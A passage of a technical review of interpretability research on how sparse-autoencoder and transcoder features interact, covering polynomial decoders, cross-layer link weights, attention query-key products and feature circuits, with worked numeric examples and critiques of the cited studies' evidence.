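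$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, q_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} f_i f_j f_k\, t_{ijk}$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the direction that a pair of features adds, $t_{ijk}$ is the direction that a triple adds, and $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned weights. Setting both weights to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

Learning a separate $q_{ij}$ for each of the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 103 billion parameters for GPT-2 small. PolySAE instead gives each feature one vector $u_i$ and computes everything from their weighted sum:

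$$s = \sum_i f_i u_i \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b + C_1 s + \lambda_2\, C_2 (\bar{s} * \bar{s}) + \lambda_3\, C_3 (\bar{s} * \bar{s} * \bar{s})$$

For GPT-2 small, $s$ has 768 entries and $\bar{s}$ contains the first 64 of them. The symbol $*$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and the matrices $C$ turn the results into directions in the model's activations. Expanding the square gives $q_{ij} = C_2(\bar{u}_i * \bar{u}_j)$. This form adds about 690,000 parameters, less than 3 percent of the SAE's parameter count, and made training about 20 percent slower.

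The interaction strength of a pair is the length of the direction it adds, scaled by $\lambda_2$:

$$B_{ij} = \lambda_2\, \lVert C_2 (\bar{u}_i * \bar{u}_j) \rVert$$

One of the published pairs is a feature for "secret" and "hidden" and a feature for Snowden and WikiLeaks. Both fire on "WikiSecrets", the title of a television documentary. The paper doesn't list the weights, so suppose that $\bar{s}$ has two entries instead of 64, that the secrecy feature has activation 3 and $\bar{u}$ = (0.4, 0.2), and that the WikiLeaks feature has activation 2 and $\bar{u}$ = (0.3, −0.1):

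| Active features | $\bar{s}$ | $\bar{s} * \bar{s}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Secrecy | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.44, 0.36) |
| WikiLeaks | (0.6, −0.2) | (0.36, 0.04) |
| Both | (1.8, 0.4) | (3.24, 0.16) |

The second difference of the last column is (1.44, −0.24). If $\lambda_2$ is 0.5 and $C_2$ preserves lengths, the pair adds a vector of length 0.73 that neither feature adds alone. In an ordinary SAE, the second difference of the reconstruction is always zero. The interaction strength is 0.5 times the length of (0.12, −0.02), or 0.061, and multiplying it by 2 × 3 × 2 gives 0.73 again.

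The strength depends only on the weights, so it is defined even for two features that never fire together. It leaves out the cubic terms, which can also change what a pair adds. A feature with large entries in $\bar{u}_i$ will tend to have high strength with many partners, so this score may produce hubs, as the crosscoder score did.

The low-rank form also limits what the products can express. In all four models tested, $C_1$ is square. If it is also invertible, the linear sum $C_1 s$ determines $s$, which determines the products. PolySAE then adds the same correction to any two sets of features with the same linear sum. For example, a single "Starbucks" feature whose linear contribution equaled that of "star" and "coffee" together would get the same correction as the pair. The pair's product is also nonzero whenever both features fire, so on a given token it doesn't show whether they compose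 or merely co-occur, although making this distinction was the main motivation for the design.

### Easier probing without better reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues compared polynomial and ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. They used TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, as well as Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once. Every dictionary had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token.

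The products did not improve reconstruction overall. PolySAE's squared error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. Most differences were small, such as 0.55 against 0.52 for GPT-2 small with TopK. PolySAE could have matched the ordinary SAE by setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero, so the higher errors must come from its training rather than a limit of the decoder. The language models performed about equally well when run on PolySAE's reconstructions and on the ordinary SAE's.

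The improvement was in probing. For each of six text-classification tasks, the researchers chose the feature whose average activation differed most between two classes and trained a classifier on that feature alone. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier. They also reported how much the score rose when the classifier used five features. Averaged over the three kinds of SAE, the results were:

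| Model | One feature: SAE, PolySAE | Five features: SAE, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2, 77.9 | 80.5, 84.6 |
| Pythia 410M | 66.8, 76.3 | 77.8, 86.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 68.3, 76.8 | 78.6, 87.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5, 67.8 | 78.0, 78.4 |

PolySAE's average advantage is about 8 points with one feature and 5.5 with five. On Gemma, the largest of the four models, the advantage almost disappears with five features.

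This is only indirect evidence about interactions because the classifier uses the features' activations, not their products. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, which leaves the individual features cleaner. The shared vectors $u_i$ could also be responsible. PolySAE requires the matrix formed by these vectors to have orthonormal columns, and this requirement raised the F1 score on GPT-2 small from 75.0 to 77.9. Every version in that comparison had products, so it can't separate their effect from that of the shared vectors. Testing a linear decoder built from the same vectors under the same requirement would separate the two effects.

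### Interaction strength and frequency

Koromilas and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the learned interaction strength of two features and how often they fire together, so counting co-activations would not give the same information. They used a million web documents and the 10,000 features with the most total activation in a GPT-2 small dictionary, which form about 50 million pairs. For an ordinary SAE, the correlation between the covariance of two features' activations and their number of joint firings was 0.82.

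The first figure is good evidence that the strengths don't simply follow frequency. The second isn't a fair baseline, because the covariance and the count come from the same activations and should be similar. Decoder cosine similarity would be a better comparison, since it also depends only on weights. Random weights would also produce a correlation near zero, so such a correlation doesn't show that the strengths capture composition.

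To test for composition, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the typical tokens of two features and texts on which both fired, and had it rate how well the texts matched the concept the two features would form together. Of 70,000 pairs with non-negligible strength, 8,550 (12 percent) scored above 0.9. The paper does not report this percentage for pairs that fire together but have low strength, so it is unclear whether a high strength makes a meaningful combination more likely.

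The published examples have a similar weakness. On "WikiSecrets", the paper contrasts PolySAE's pair of features with one ordinary SAE feature for "secret" and "secrets". But the ordinary SAE has 64 active features on that token, and another of them may respond to WikiLeaks.

Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts, using 12 prompts for each. Steering with PolySAE's features raised the target word's rank among the possible next words in 230 of the 324 cases and lowered it in three. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27 concepts. For the combination of secrecy and WikiLeaks, where the target word was "leaks", steering with PolySAE's features made the model write about "a series of leaked documents", while steering with the ordinary SAE's features left its original continuation unchanged.

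However, the experiment steered with $d_i + d_j$, the sum of the two ordinary decoder vectors, rather than the learned interaction direction $q_{ij}$. It therefore shows that PolySAE's individual features are useful for steering, but doesn't test the interactions. The researchers also took the concepts from examples they had found with PolySAE, which probably favoured it.

### Claflin's integration features

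Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, proposes that networks store both which concepts are present and how they combine. The method adds a factorization machine, a model that predicts a quantity from single inputs and from products of pairs, to an SAE with 50,000 features. It has a linear part and a part for products:

$$\sum_i f_i w_i + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i f_i v_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (f_i v_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(v_i * v_j)$$

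The formula squares vectors entry by entry, and each $v_i$ has 300 entries. The paper omits the square brackets, but the standard form needs them to remove each feature's product with itself. With the activations and two-entry vectors from the WikiLeaks example, the formula gives (0.72, −0.12). A small neural network then turns the products into a correction to the reconstruction.

In the sequential version, Claflin trained the SAE first and then trained the factorization machine to predict its reconstruction error. This reduced the error by 23.4 percent, but the linear part accounted for 95.5 percent of the correction. In the joint version, all parts trained together, and the error was 41.3 percent lower than the ordinary SAE's. Claflin also measured how far the language model's predictions moved when a reconstruction replaced its activations:

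| Part added to the SAE | Reduction in divergence from the original predictions | Improvement in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Products | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

The products help on their own, but they add only 1.0 and 0.5 percentage points to what the linear part achieves, so most of the headline improvement is not evidence of interactions.

The linear part may not need a new architecture. If it uses the same activations as the SAE's decoder, it only changes each decoder vector from $d_i$ to $d_i + w_i$, which an ordinary SAE could learn. The baseline may have been weak, since training used only five million tokens, compared with at least 300 million for PolySAE. In the sequential comparison, the baseline also used only the SAE's 250 most active features. Its error was 0.367, which the factorization machine reduced to 0.281. The paper gives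 the SAE's reconstruction loss as 0.136, so if these figures are on the same scale, restricting the features added more error than the factorization machine removed.

Claflin then looked for individual interactions by training a second SAE on the 300-dimensional product part. One of its 7,500 features responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion between texts. Changing this feature's activation affected four groups of words, such as formal emotional words and casual neutral ones. The effects of formality and emotion on these changes were not additive (p = 0.027).

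This is weak evidence that the formality and emotion features interact, because the analysis compared groups of output words and did not switch the two original features on and off separately. A single steering vector that raised only casual emotional words would give the same pattern. The result also comes from one feature, chosen for its sensitivity to formality and emotion, in one layer of a three-billion-parameter model. Claflin could not interpret such features from the texts that activated them most, which mainly showed words like "that" and closing brackets.

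### Interactions at one site and in later layers

A product term in a decoder describes the activations at one site in the network. It may reflect a combination that earlier layers computed, for example if an MLP layer detected "star" and "coffee" together and wrote a direction for the company into the residual stream. The product term doesn't show what later layers do with the two features. Those layers may not use the extra direction, or may only add its effect to those of "star" and "coffee".

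Conversely, two features can add exactly at one site and still act as a logical "and" at a later ReLU. Ma and colleagues similarly distinguish polynomial SAEs, which describe reconstruction, from their own measure of how features combine in the model's behaviour. The departures from additivity they measured arise in later layers, even though the SAE's decoder is linear.

A product term can also correct a mistake by the encoder. Suppose that the network stores two concepts as unit vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ with a cosine of 0.5, and simply adds them when both are present. The encoder reads along each direction and subtracts 0.5, and the decoder vectors are $2a_1$ and $2a_2$:

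| Concepts present | Encoder activations | Linear reconstruction | True activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.5, 0 | $a_1$ | $a_1$ |
| Second only | 0, 0.5 | $a_2$ | $a_2$ |
| Both | 1, 1 | $2a_1 + 2a_2$ | $a_1 + a_2$ |

Adding $-f_1 f_2 (a_1 + a_2)$ makes every reconstruction exact. Because the encoder overestimates both concepts when they occur together, the decoder would learn a strong interaction even though the network doesn't combine them. Refitting the strengths of the active features by least squares, without product terms, would expose this case by removing the error.

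*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) puts the products in the encoder instead. Each feature is a weighted sum of squared dot products with the activation, such as $(w_1 \cdot x)^2 - (w_2 \cdot x)^2$, which is large when the first direction is present and the second is not. Combining several dot products in one feature reduced the reconstruction error. But this autoencoder reconstructs the products of the activation's entries, so its error isn't comparable with PolySAE's. The encoder's products describe what a single feature detects and don't provide an interaction score for two sparse features.

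### Whether a larger ordinary dictionary would do as well

An ordinary SAE can imitate a product by learning a separate feature for the combination. If "star" and "coffee" each fired at a fixed strength, a third feature that fired only when both did could add exactly the missing direction. If their strengths varied, one such feature would only approximate the product.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found evidence that larger dictionaries learn features that combine concepts. They studied SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the layer that PolySAE also used. Some features in larger dictionaries had decoder vectors close to those of several features in a smaller one. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist",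 "Germany" and "famous person". Sparsity encourages such combinations even when the concepts are independent, because one active "blue square" feature can replace separate "blue" and "square" features.

The comparisons in *PolySAE* only partly address this alternative. Koromilas and colleagues varied the dictionary size from about 2,000 to 16,000 features and found that PolySAE had higher probing scores at every sparsity level. The gap was clearer when more features were active. Dictionary size within this range therefore doesn't seem to explain the advantage. But they tested no ordinary SAE with more than 16,384 features, and giving each of the 8,550 highly rated combinations its own feature would require about 25,000. An ordinary SAE with as many parameters as PolySAE would be too weak a control, because the extra parameters would add only about 450 features.

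Probing with a single feature could also put a larger dictionary at a disadvantage, because feature splitting may leave no single feature that identifies the whole class. A fair comparison would include classifiers that use several features and keep the number of active features per token fixed.

Claflin acknowledges that much larger SAEs might learn the combinations that the linear part captures. As a control, Claflin trained a second SAE on the first one's errors, but the paper gives no figures for it. The paper's one-sentence description of the result could mean either that the second SAE didn't reduce the error or that it reduced it about as much as the factorization machine did.

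Some evidence suggests that adding features won't remove all of the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the part of an SAE's error that is linearly predictable from the part that isn't. Further SAEs learned the nonlinear part less well, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered linear features. Products of features could account for some of this error, but so could other nonlinear structure or mistakes by the encoder.

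## Links between features across layers and token positions

Product terms in a decoder apply at one site in a network. Following a computation from layer to layer also requires links, in which an earlier feature raises or lowers a later one. A link involves only two features and can be linear, whereas an interaction occurs when two features' effects on a third quantity don't add.

Two links can produce an interaction, but they don't have to. Suppose that features A and B, each at strength 1, both have a link of weight 0.5 to a later feature C, which applies a ReLU to its input:

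| Bias of C | Activation of C: neither, A, B, both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 1.2 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.2 |

The link weights are the same in both rows, but A and B interact only in the second. Strong links to C therefore show which features could interact at C, but C's bias and other inputs determine whether they do.

### Link weights from transcoders

SAE features on either side of an MLP layer have no fixed link weight, because the neurons between them are nonlinear. A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the whole layer. Its encoder takes the layer's input and its decoder predicts the layer's output, so its features replace the neurons. Each feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, and later features receive it through their encoder vectors. The link weight is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and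 the later feature's encoder vector.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. They trained them on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with up to 10 million and 30 million features. The link weight then adds up everything that feature $i$ writes before feature $j$ reads:

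$$V_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{l_i \le l < l_j} d_i^{\,l}\Big) \cdot e_j$$

Here $l_i$ and $l_j$ are the layers at which the two features read, $d_i^{\,l}$ is feature $i$'s decoder vector for layer $l$, and $e_j$ is feature $j$'s encoder vector. If feature $i$ writes (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) at three successive layers and $e_j$ is (1, −0.5), the sum of the writes is (1.5, 1.5) and the link weight is 0.75. At strength 2, feature $i$ raises the input of feature $j$ by 1.5. Decoder alignment can't provide this number because it compares the two features' decoder vectors without using their encoder vectors.

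### Links on a single prompt

An attribution graph shows the links that are active on one prompt. Each edge is the earlier feature's activation times a weight that covers both the direct route and routes through attention layers. To keep every edge linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. They also add the transcoder's errors as separate nodes, so that the edges into a feature add up to its input.

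The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of edges. Removing the least influential ones typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent.

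Their study of addition shows how links can build interactions. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph contains features for single operands, such as a number ending in 6, and "lookup table" features, such as one for a 6 and a 9 as final digits. The lookup features then link to features for sums ending in 5. This middle step is necessary because a feature that adds one contribution from each operand must satisfy

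$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)$$

where $h$ is the feature's input. If the feature fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and couldn't stand for "the sum is 5". A lookup feature avoids the problem because it has to detect only one combination, as C did with a bias of −0.8.

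The links describe how the transcoder computes its outputs, and the language model may compute the same outputs differently. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. The construction partly guarantees this agreement, because a direct link almost has to agree with the ablation result when attention is held fixed. The test is therefore informative about effects that travel through other features. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the model and its local replacement, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

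Links also depend on the choice of dictionary. For an analogy between capitals and countries, separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder had Copenhagen features only at the first layer, since those could write directly to all later layers. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the model works through such a chain, the shorter graph shows the wrong mechanism.

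### Large weights that never act

The weights $V_{ij}$ are the same for every prompt, unlike the edges of an attribution graph. Superposition makes it hard to read a model's circuits directly from these weights, because overlapping vectors give almost every pair of features a nonzero weight. In the earlier example of three concepts 120 degrees apart, a feature that writes along one direction has a link weight of −0.5 to a feature that reads along either of the others.

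Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They sampled 1,000 features of the 18-layer model and checked their links on about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile joined features that never fired together in the sample, so those weights had no effect there. The sample may have missed rare tokens on which some of these links do have an effect, and Ameisen and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

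Restricting the analysis to a narrow task removes much of the interference, since it leaves only features that the task activates. Most edges among the addition features were interpretable after this restriction. For a whole dictionary, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the link weight by statistics about co-activation. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which they credit to earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues, is

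$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(f_j > 0)\, f_i\big]\, V_{ij}$$

The expectation averages over tokens, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}(f_j > 0)$ is 1 when the later feature fires and 0 otherwise. Because weak activations often have unclear meanings, the target-weighted form (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the later feature fires strongly:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_i]}{\mathbb{E}[f_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

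Suppose that the later feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, at strength 5 on half of them and strength 1 on the other half. Five earlier features could have these scores:

| Earlier feature | Link weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires with the later feature | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fires at strength 2 on its 50 strong tokens | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| Fires at strength 2 on its 50 weak tokens | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
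| Fires at strength 20 on every token | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Silences the later feature whenever it fires | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The large weight in the first row falls to zero, as intended. In the 18-layer model, TWERA had a similar effect on a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of that feature's largest raw link weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these unrelated features and kept the plausible ones, including a feature for ultimate frisbee.

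The fourth row illustrates a weakness that Ameisen and colleagues report. Many extremely small link weights had high TWERA values, so the co-activation statistics changed the ranking by much more than removing interference would. If both features always fire at strength 1, the multiplier in ERA is their joint firing rate, and the one in TWERA is the conditional rate $P(i \mid j)$. Neither multiplier corrects for how often the earlier feature fires, so dense features get high scores here too. Dividing by the earlier feature's average activation as well would turn the multiplier into a form of lift, which overrates rare features instead.

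The last row shows the other weakness they identify. A link that always silences the later feature looks the same as interference, because it prevents the co-activation that the score requires. Such links matter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, where features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features, which helps explain when the model answers and when it declines. Both scores also leave out links that pass through attention.

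### Measuring what a link does to the output

Co-activation shows that a link could have had an effect, but not whether that effect reached the model's output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which it rewrote as about 331 million link weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits. The links from 4,096 features to 4,096 logits number 16.8 million, but they all pass through a 256-dimensional residual stream. Only about 2.1 million numbers determine these links, so they can't all be set independently during training.

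They define a link's effectiveness as an estimate of how far removing it would move the model's predictions, measured by the KL divergence. For a link of weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of a token with probability $p$, this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p(1-p)\big]$$

With $s = 1$, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02, which is 2,500 times as high. A link's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the link is removed, so a harmful link has negative helpfulness.

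The largest weight from the token "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. This link is harmful whenever it has any effect, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective links. It is a clear case of interference because both ends of the link are tokens, so a badly learned feature can't explain it. Ranking links by effectiveness instead of weight puts "E", the correct ending of ACETYLCHOLINE, in second place.

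Turner and colleagues' measure also counts inhibition that ERA misses. Suppose that a feature's input is −1, of which an active earlier feature contributes −3. ERA scores this link as zero because the later feature is inactive. Without the link, the input would be 2 and the feature would fire, so their measure gives the link an effect of −2. They found that their measure otherwise agrees closely with a version of expected attribution that has similar adjustments, and they don't think a better score is the main thing missing.

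Their pruning results support that view. Removing the 70 percent of links with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 30 percent amounts to about 99 million links, or 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 48 percent of the links were helpful on average. Interference is part of why circuits are hard to read from weights, but filtering it out here still left a great many links.

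Examining each route into a feature separately can also be misleading. One feature fired on line breaks in code, but its largest positive direct links came from token positions. Those positions also had an almost exactly opposite effect on the feature through attention, so the two routes together contributed a nearly constant amount. Negative links from whitespace tokens were more informative. They kept the feature from firing on whitespace tokens unless attention contributed a lot.

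Training can also limit the number of links. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* masks link weights so that each feature can depend on only a few earlier features. This addresses interference more directly than correcting for it after training, but it could also force the dictionary to describe a dense computation as a sparse one.

### Products of features in attention

An attention layer multiplies pairs of features together. Each attention head computes an attention score for every position it can attend to, by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from that position. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight.

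The appendix of *Interactions between crosscoder features* writes each position's activation as an average for that position plus a sum of features. The score then has four parts. Average query with average key describes where the head looks by default, and average query with specific key describes tokens that attract it whatever the current token is. Specific query with average key usually adds about the same amount at every position, which the softmax cancels. The fourth part contains the products of features:

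$$S_{qp} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(q)\, f_j(p)\; (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j)$$

Here $q$ is the query position, $p$ is the key position, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. The last factor is a fixed coefficient for each ordered pair of features and can be computed once from the weights. With activations of 2 and 3 and a coefficient of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If only one feature is active, the pair adds nothing, so the second difference is also 3.

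In an MLP layer, the interaction depends on a changing baseline, but here each pair's interaction is known exactly. The softmax brings the dependence on context back, because positions compete for attention. Suppose that the head sees three positions and the pair affects only the first:

| Scores of the other two positions | Attention to the first position without the pair's product | With it | Second difference |
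|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 5, 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The same product therefore has a much smaller effect when another position already has a high score.

The paper plots the coefficients for the features active at two positions of one example text, after scaling for the features' typical activations. One pair had a much larger coefficient than any other. A short list of pairs could describe most of what a head responds to if this held generally, but a single plot from one head of a small model can't establish that, and the paper presents it only as grounds for hope. Large coefficients may also result from interference. Turner and colleagues found that query-key weights in their model showed the same mixture of helpful, harmful and ineffective links as the other kinds of weights.

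### Tracing why a head attends

Holding attention fixed makes attribution graphs uninformative when the main step in a computation is selecting which token position to attend to. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph shows a link from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word.

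Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part by listing the products of query and key features for each relevant head. To find the relevant heads, they calculate how much each head contributes to a link. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

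$$f_s\, f_t\, \big(d_t \cdot O_h V_h\, d_s\big)\; \alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices with which the head reads and writes information, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention from the target position to the source position. If the first three factors multiply to 3, the contribution is 2.7 with an attention of 0.9 and 0.3 with an attention of 0.1. The products of query and key features thus control the strength of a link between two other features. A score for the source and target alone would miss the features that open this route.

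The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore used an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link passes through at most one attention layer. However, links through MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, become nonlinear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

In the "Aunt Sally" case, the heads that carried "Sally" forward responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the key-side features for names of aunts and uncles made the model suggest generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This required changing between 3 and 10 percent of all heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Because a mechanism like this involves many heads, coefficients for a single head may describe it incompletely.

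In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", query features for "Mary" combined with key features for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles combined with each other. Cross terms between these two pairs, such as "Mary" with names of aunts and uncles, were weak. All four kinds of feature are active together in this text, so co-activation alone wouldn't show which ones the heads combine.

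For the French question about the opposite of "petit" (small), query features for opposites interacted with key features, including some for adjectives. Inhibiting the features for opposites made the model suggest synonyms of "petit", and inhibiting the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect. If the attention had depended on a single product of a query feature and a key feature, removing either one would have had the same effect, so the difference suggests that other terms contributed. Kamath and colleagues also conclude that the model mixes at least two mechanisms here.

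The most surprising case concerned checking statements. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers yes, and asked whether it is red, it answers no. Kamath and colleagues expected it to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. They instead found two sets of heads that test the combination directly:

| Query and key features | "Concordance" heads | "Discordance" heads |
|---|---|---|
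| Yellow and banana | Raises attention | Lowers attention |
| Red and banana | Lowers attention | Raises attention |

In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads. The attention shifted as predicted, and the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23. The intervention is stronger evidence than a large coefficient because it traces the effect of a product of features on the heads' attention and then on the answer. But the evidence comes from a few chosen prompts, and they don't know how many kinds of property these heads check.

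Listing products also has practical limits. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 products for that pair. The list explains the score at one position, but the attention there also depends on the scores at the other positions. The method calculates those too, though researchers have to look through them by hand to find the ones that mattered.

Other work groups the products into fewer components. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional signals between tokens that cause a head to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds low-dimensional parts of the query-key space in which matching queries and keys produce high scores. It applies the method to semantic categories and to "binding" features, which mark the items in a text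 that belong together. It also calculates how much of each attention score these components leave unexplained, which a list of the largest products shows only if the remaining products are added up.

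## Whether features that fire together work together in a circuit

Link weights and products of features describe single steps in a computation. Calling a group of features a circuit is a larger claim, that together they carry out the computation behind some behaviour. Suppose a model completes "The capital city of Nigeria is" with "Abuja", and its features for Nigeria and for capital cities have a high pair score. To show that they belong to the circuit for this answer, a researcher needs evidence of four things:

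- Changing an earlier feature changes a later one, so the influence has a direction.
- The effect reaches the output along a known path of features or attention heads.
- Removing the features weakens the answer.
- The model still gives the answer when only these features keep their values.

Co-activation and decoder alignment don't test any of these. A second difference tests the effect of removing features, but it doesn't show the path from the features to the output.

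### Estimating the effects of features and links

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a way to measure all four with SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each feature at each token position is a node, and so is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct there. The indirect effect of a node $a$ compares two inputs:

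$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $m$ is a number computed from the model's output, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the node's value on the second input. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If $m$ is −3 on "The teacher" and rises to −1 when one feature is set to its value on "The teachers", the feature's indirect effect is 2.

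Measuring this directly takes one run per node. Attribution patching estimates it for every node at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the gradient of $m$ by the change in the node. The estimate can be wrong when the output doesn't change linearly with the node. If the output is ReLU($a$ − 1) and $a$ goes from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2, but the gradient at $a$ = 0 is zero and so is the estimate. Integrated gradients multiplies the change by the average gradient at ten points between the two values. The gradient is 1 at the seven points above 1 and zero at the other three, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate except in the earliest layers, where its estimates were too low, and used integrated gradients instead.

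To measure a link, they multiply the change in the earlier node by the rate at which the later node responds to the earlier one and the rate at which the output responds to the later node. They also subtract the effect that passes through indirect routes. For example, if a later feature responds to an earlier one at a rate of 0.8, and the route through an MLP feature between them contributes 0.5, the rate for the direct link is 0.3.

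To test a whole circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculate its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. This is the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers, similar to the fidelity of a crosscoder's reconstruction. Removing only the circuit tests completeness. The result should be close to zero. If it isn't, the rest of the model can produce the behaviour without the circuit.

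On held-out sentences testing subject-verb agreement, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. A circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. Removing only a few of the feature circuit's nodes eliminated the performance. However, the reconstruction errors are also nodes, each with many dimensions and no clear meaning, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The tests started at layer 2 because earlier nodes mostly respond to specific words that may not occur in the held-out sentences.

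Circuits that people can interpret explain less of the model's behavior. Marks and colleagues studied sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". They raised the threshold for including nodes to get a circuit small enough to label, which has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. One of its two pathways detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other uses features that detect the start of the relative clause to carry this information to the end of the clause.

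These estimates also treat each node separately, so they can miss redundant features. Measuring the faithfulness of the whole circuit would show that something is missing, but not which pair of redundant features.

More recent work builds circuits from different units. Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs from transcoder features and check the graphs by changing features in the original model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models with few nonzero weights, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) returns to ordinary neurons. If circuits are sparse in terms of neurons, the large advantage of features in Pythia-70M may be specific to that model or to how the neuron circuits were found.

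### Building components from co-activation

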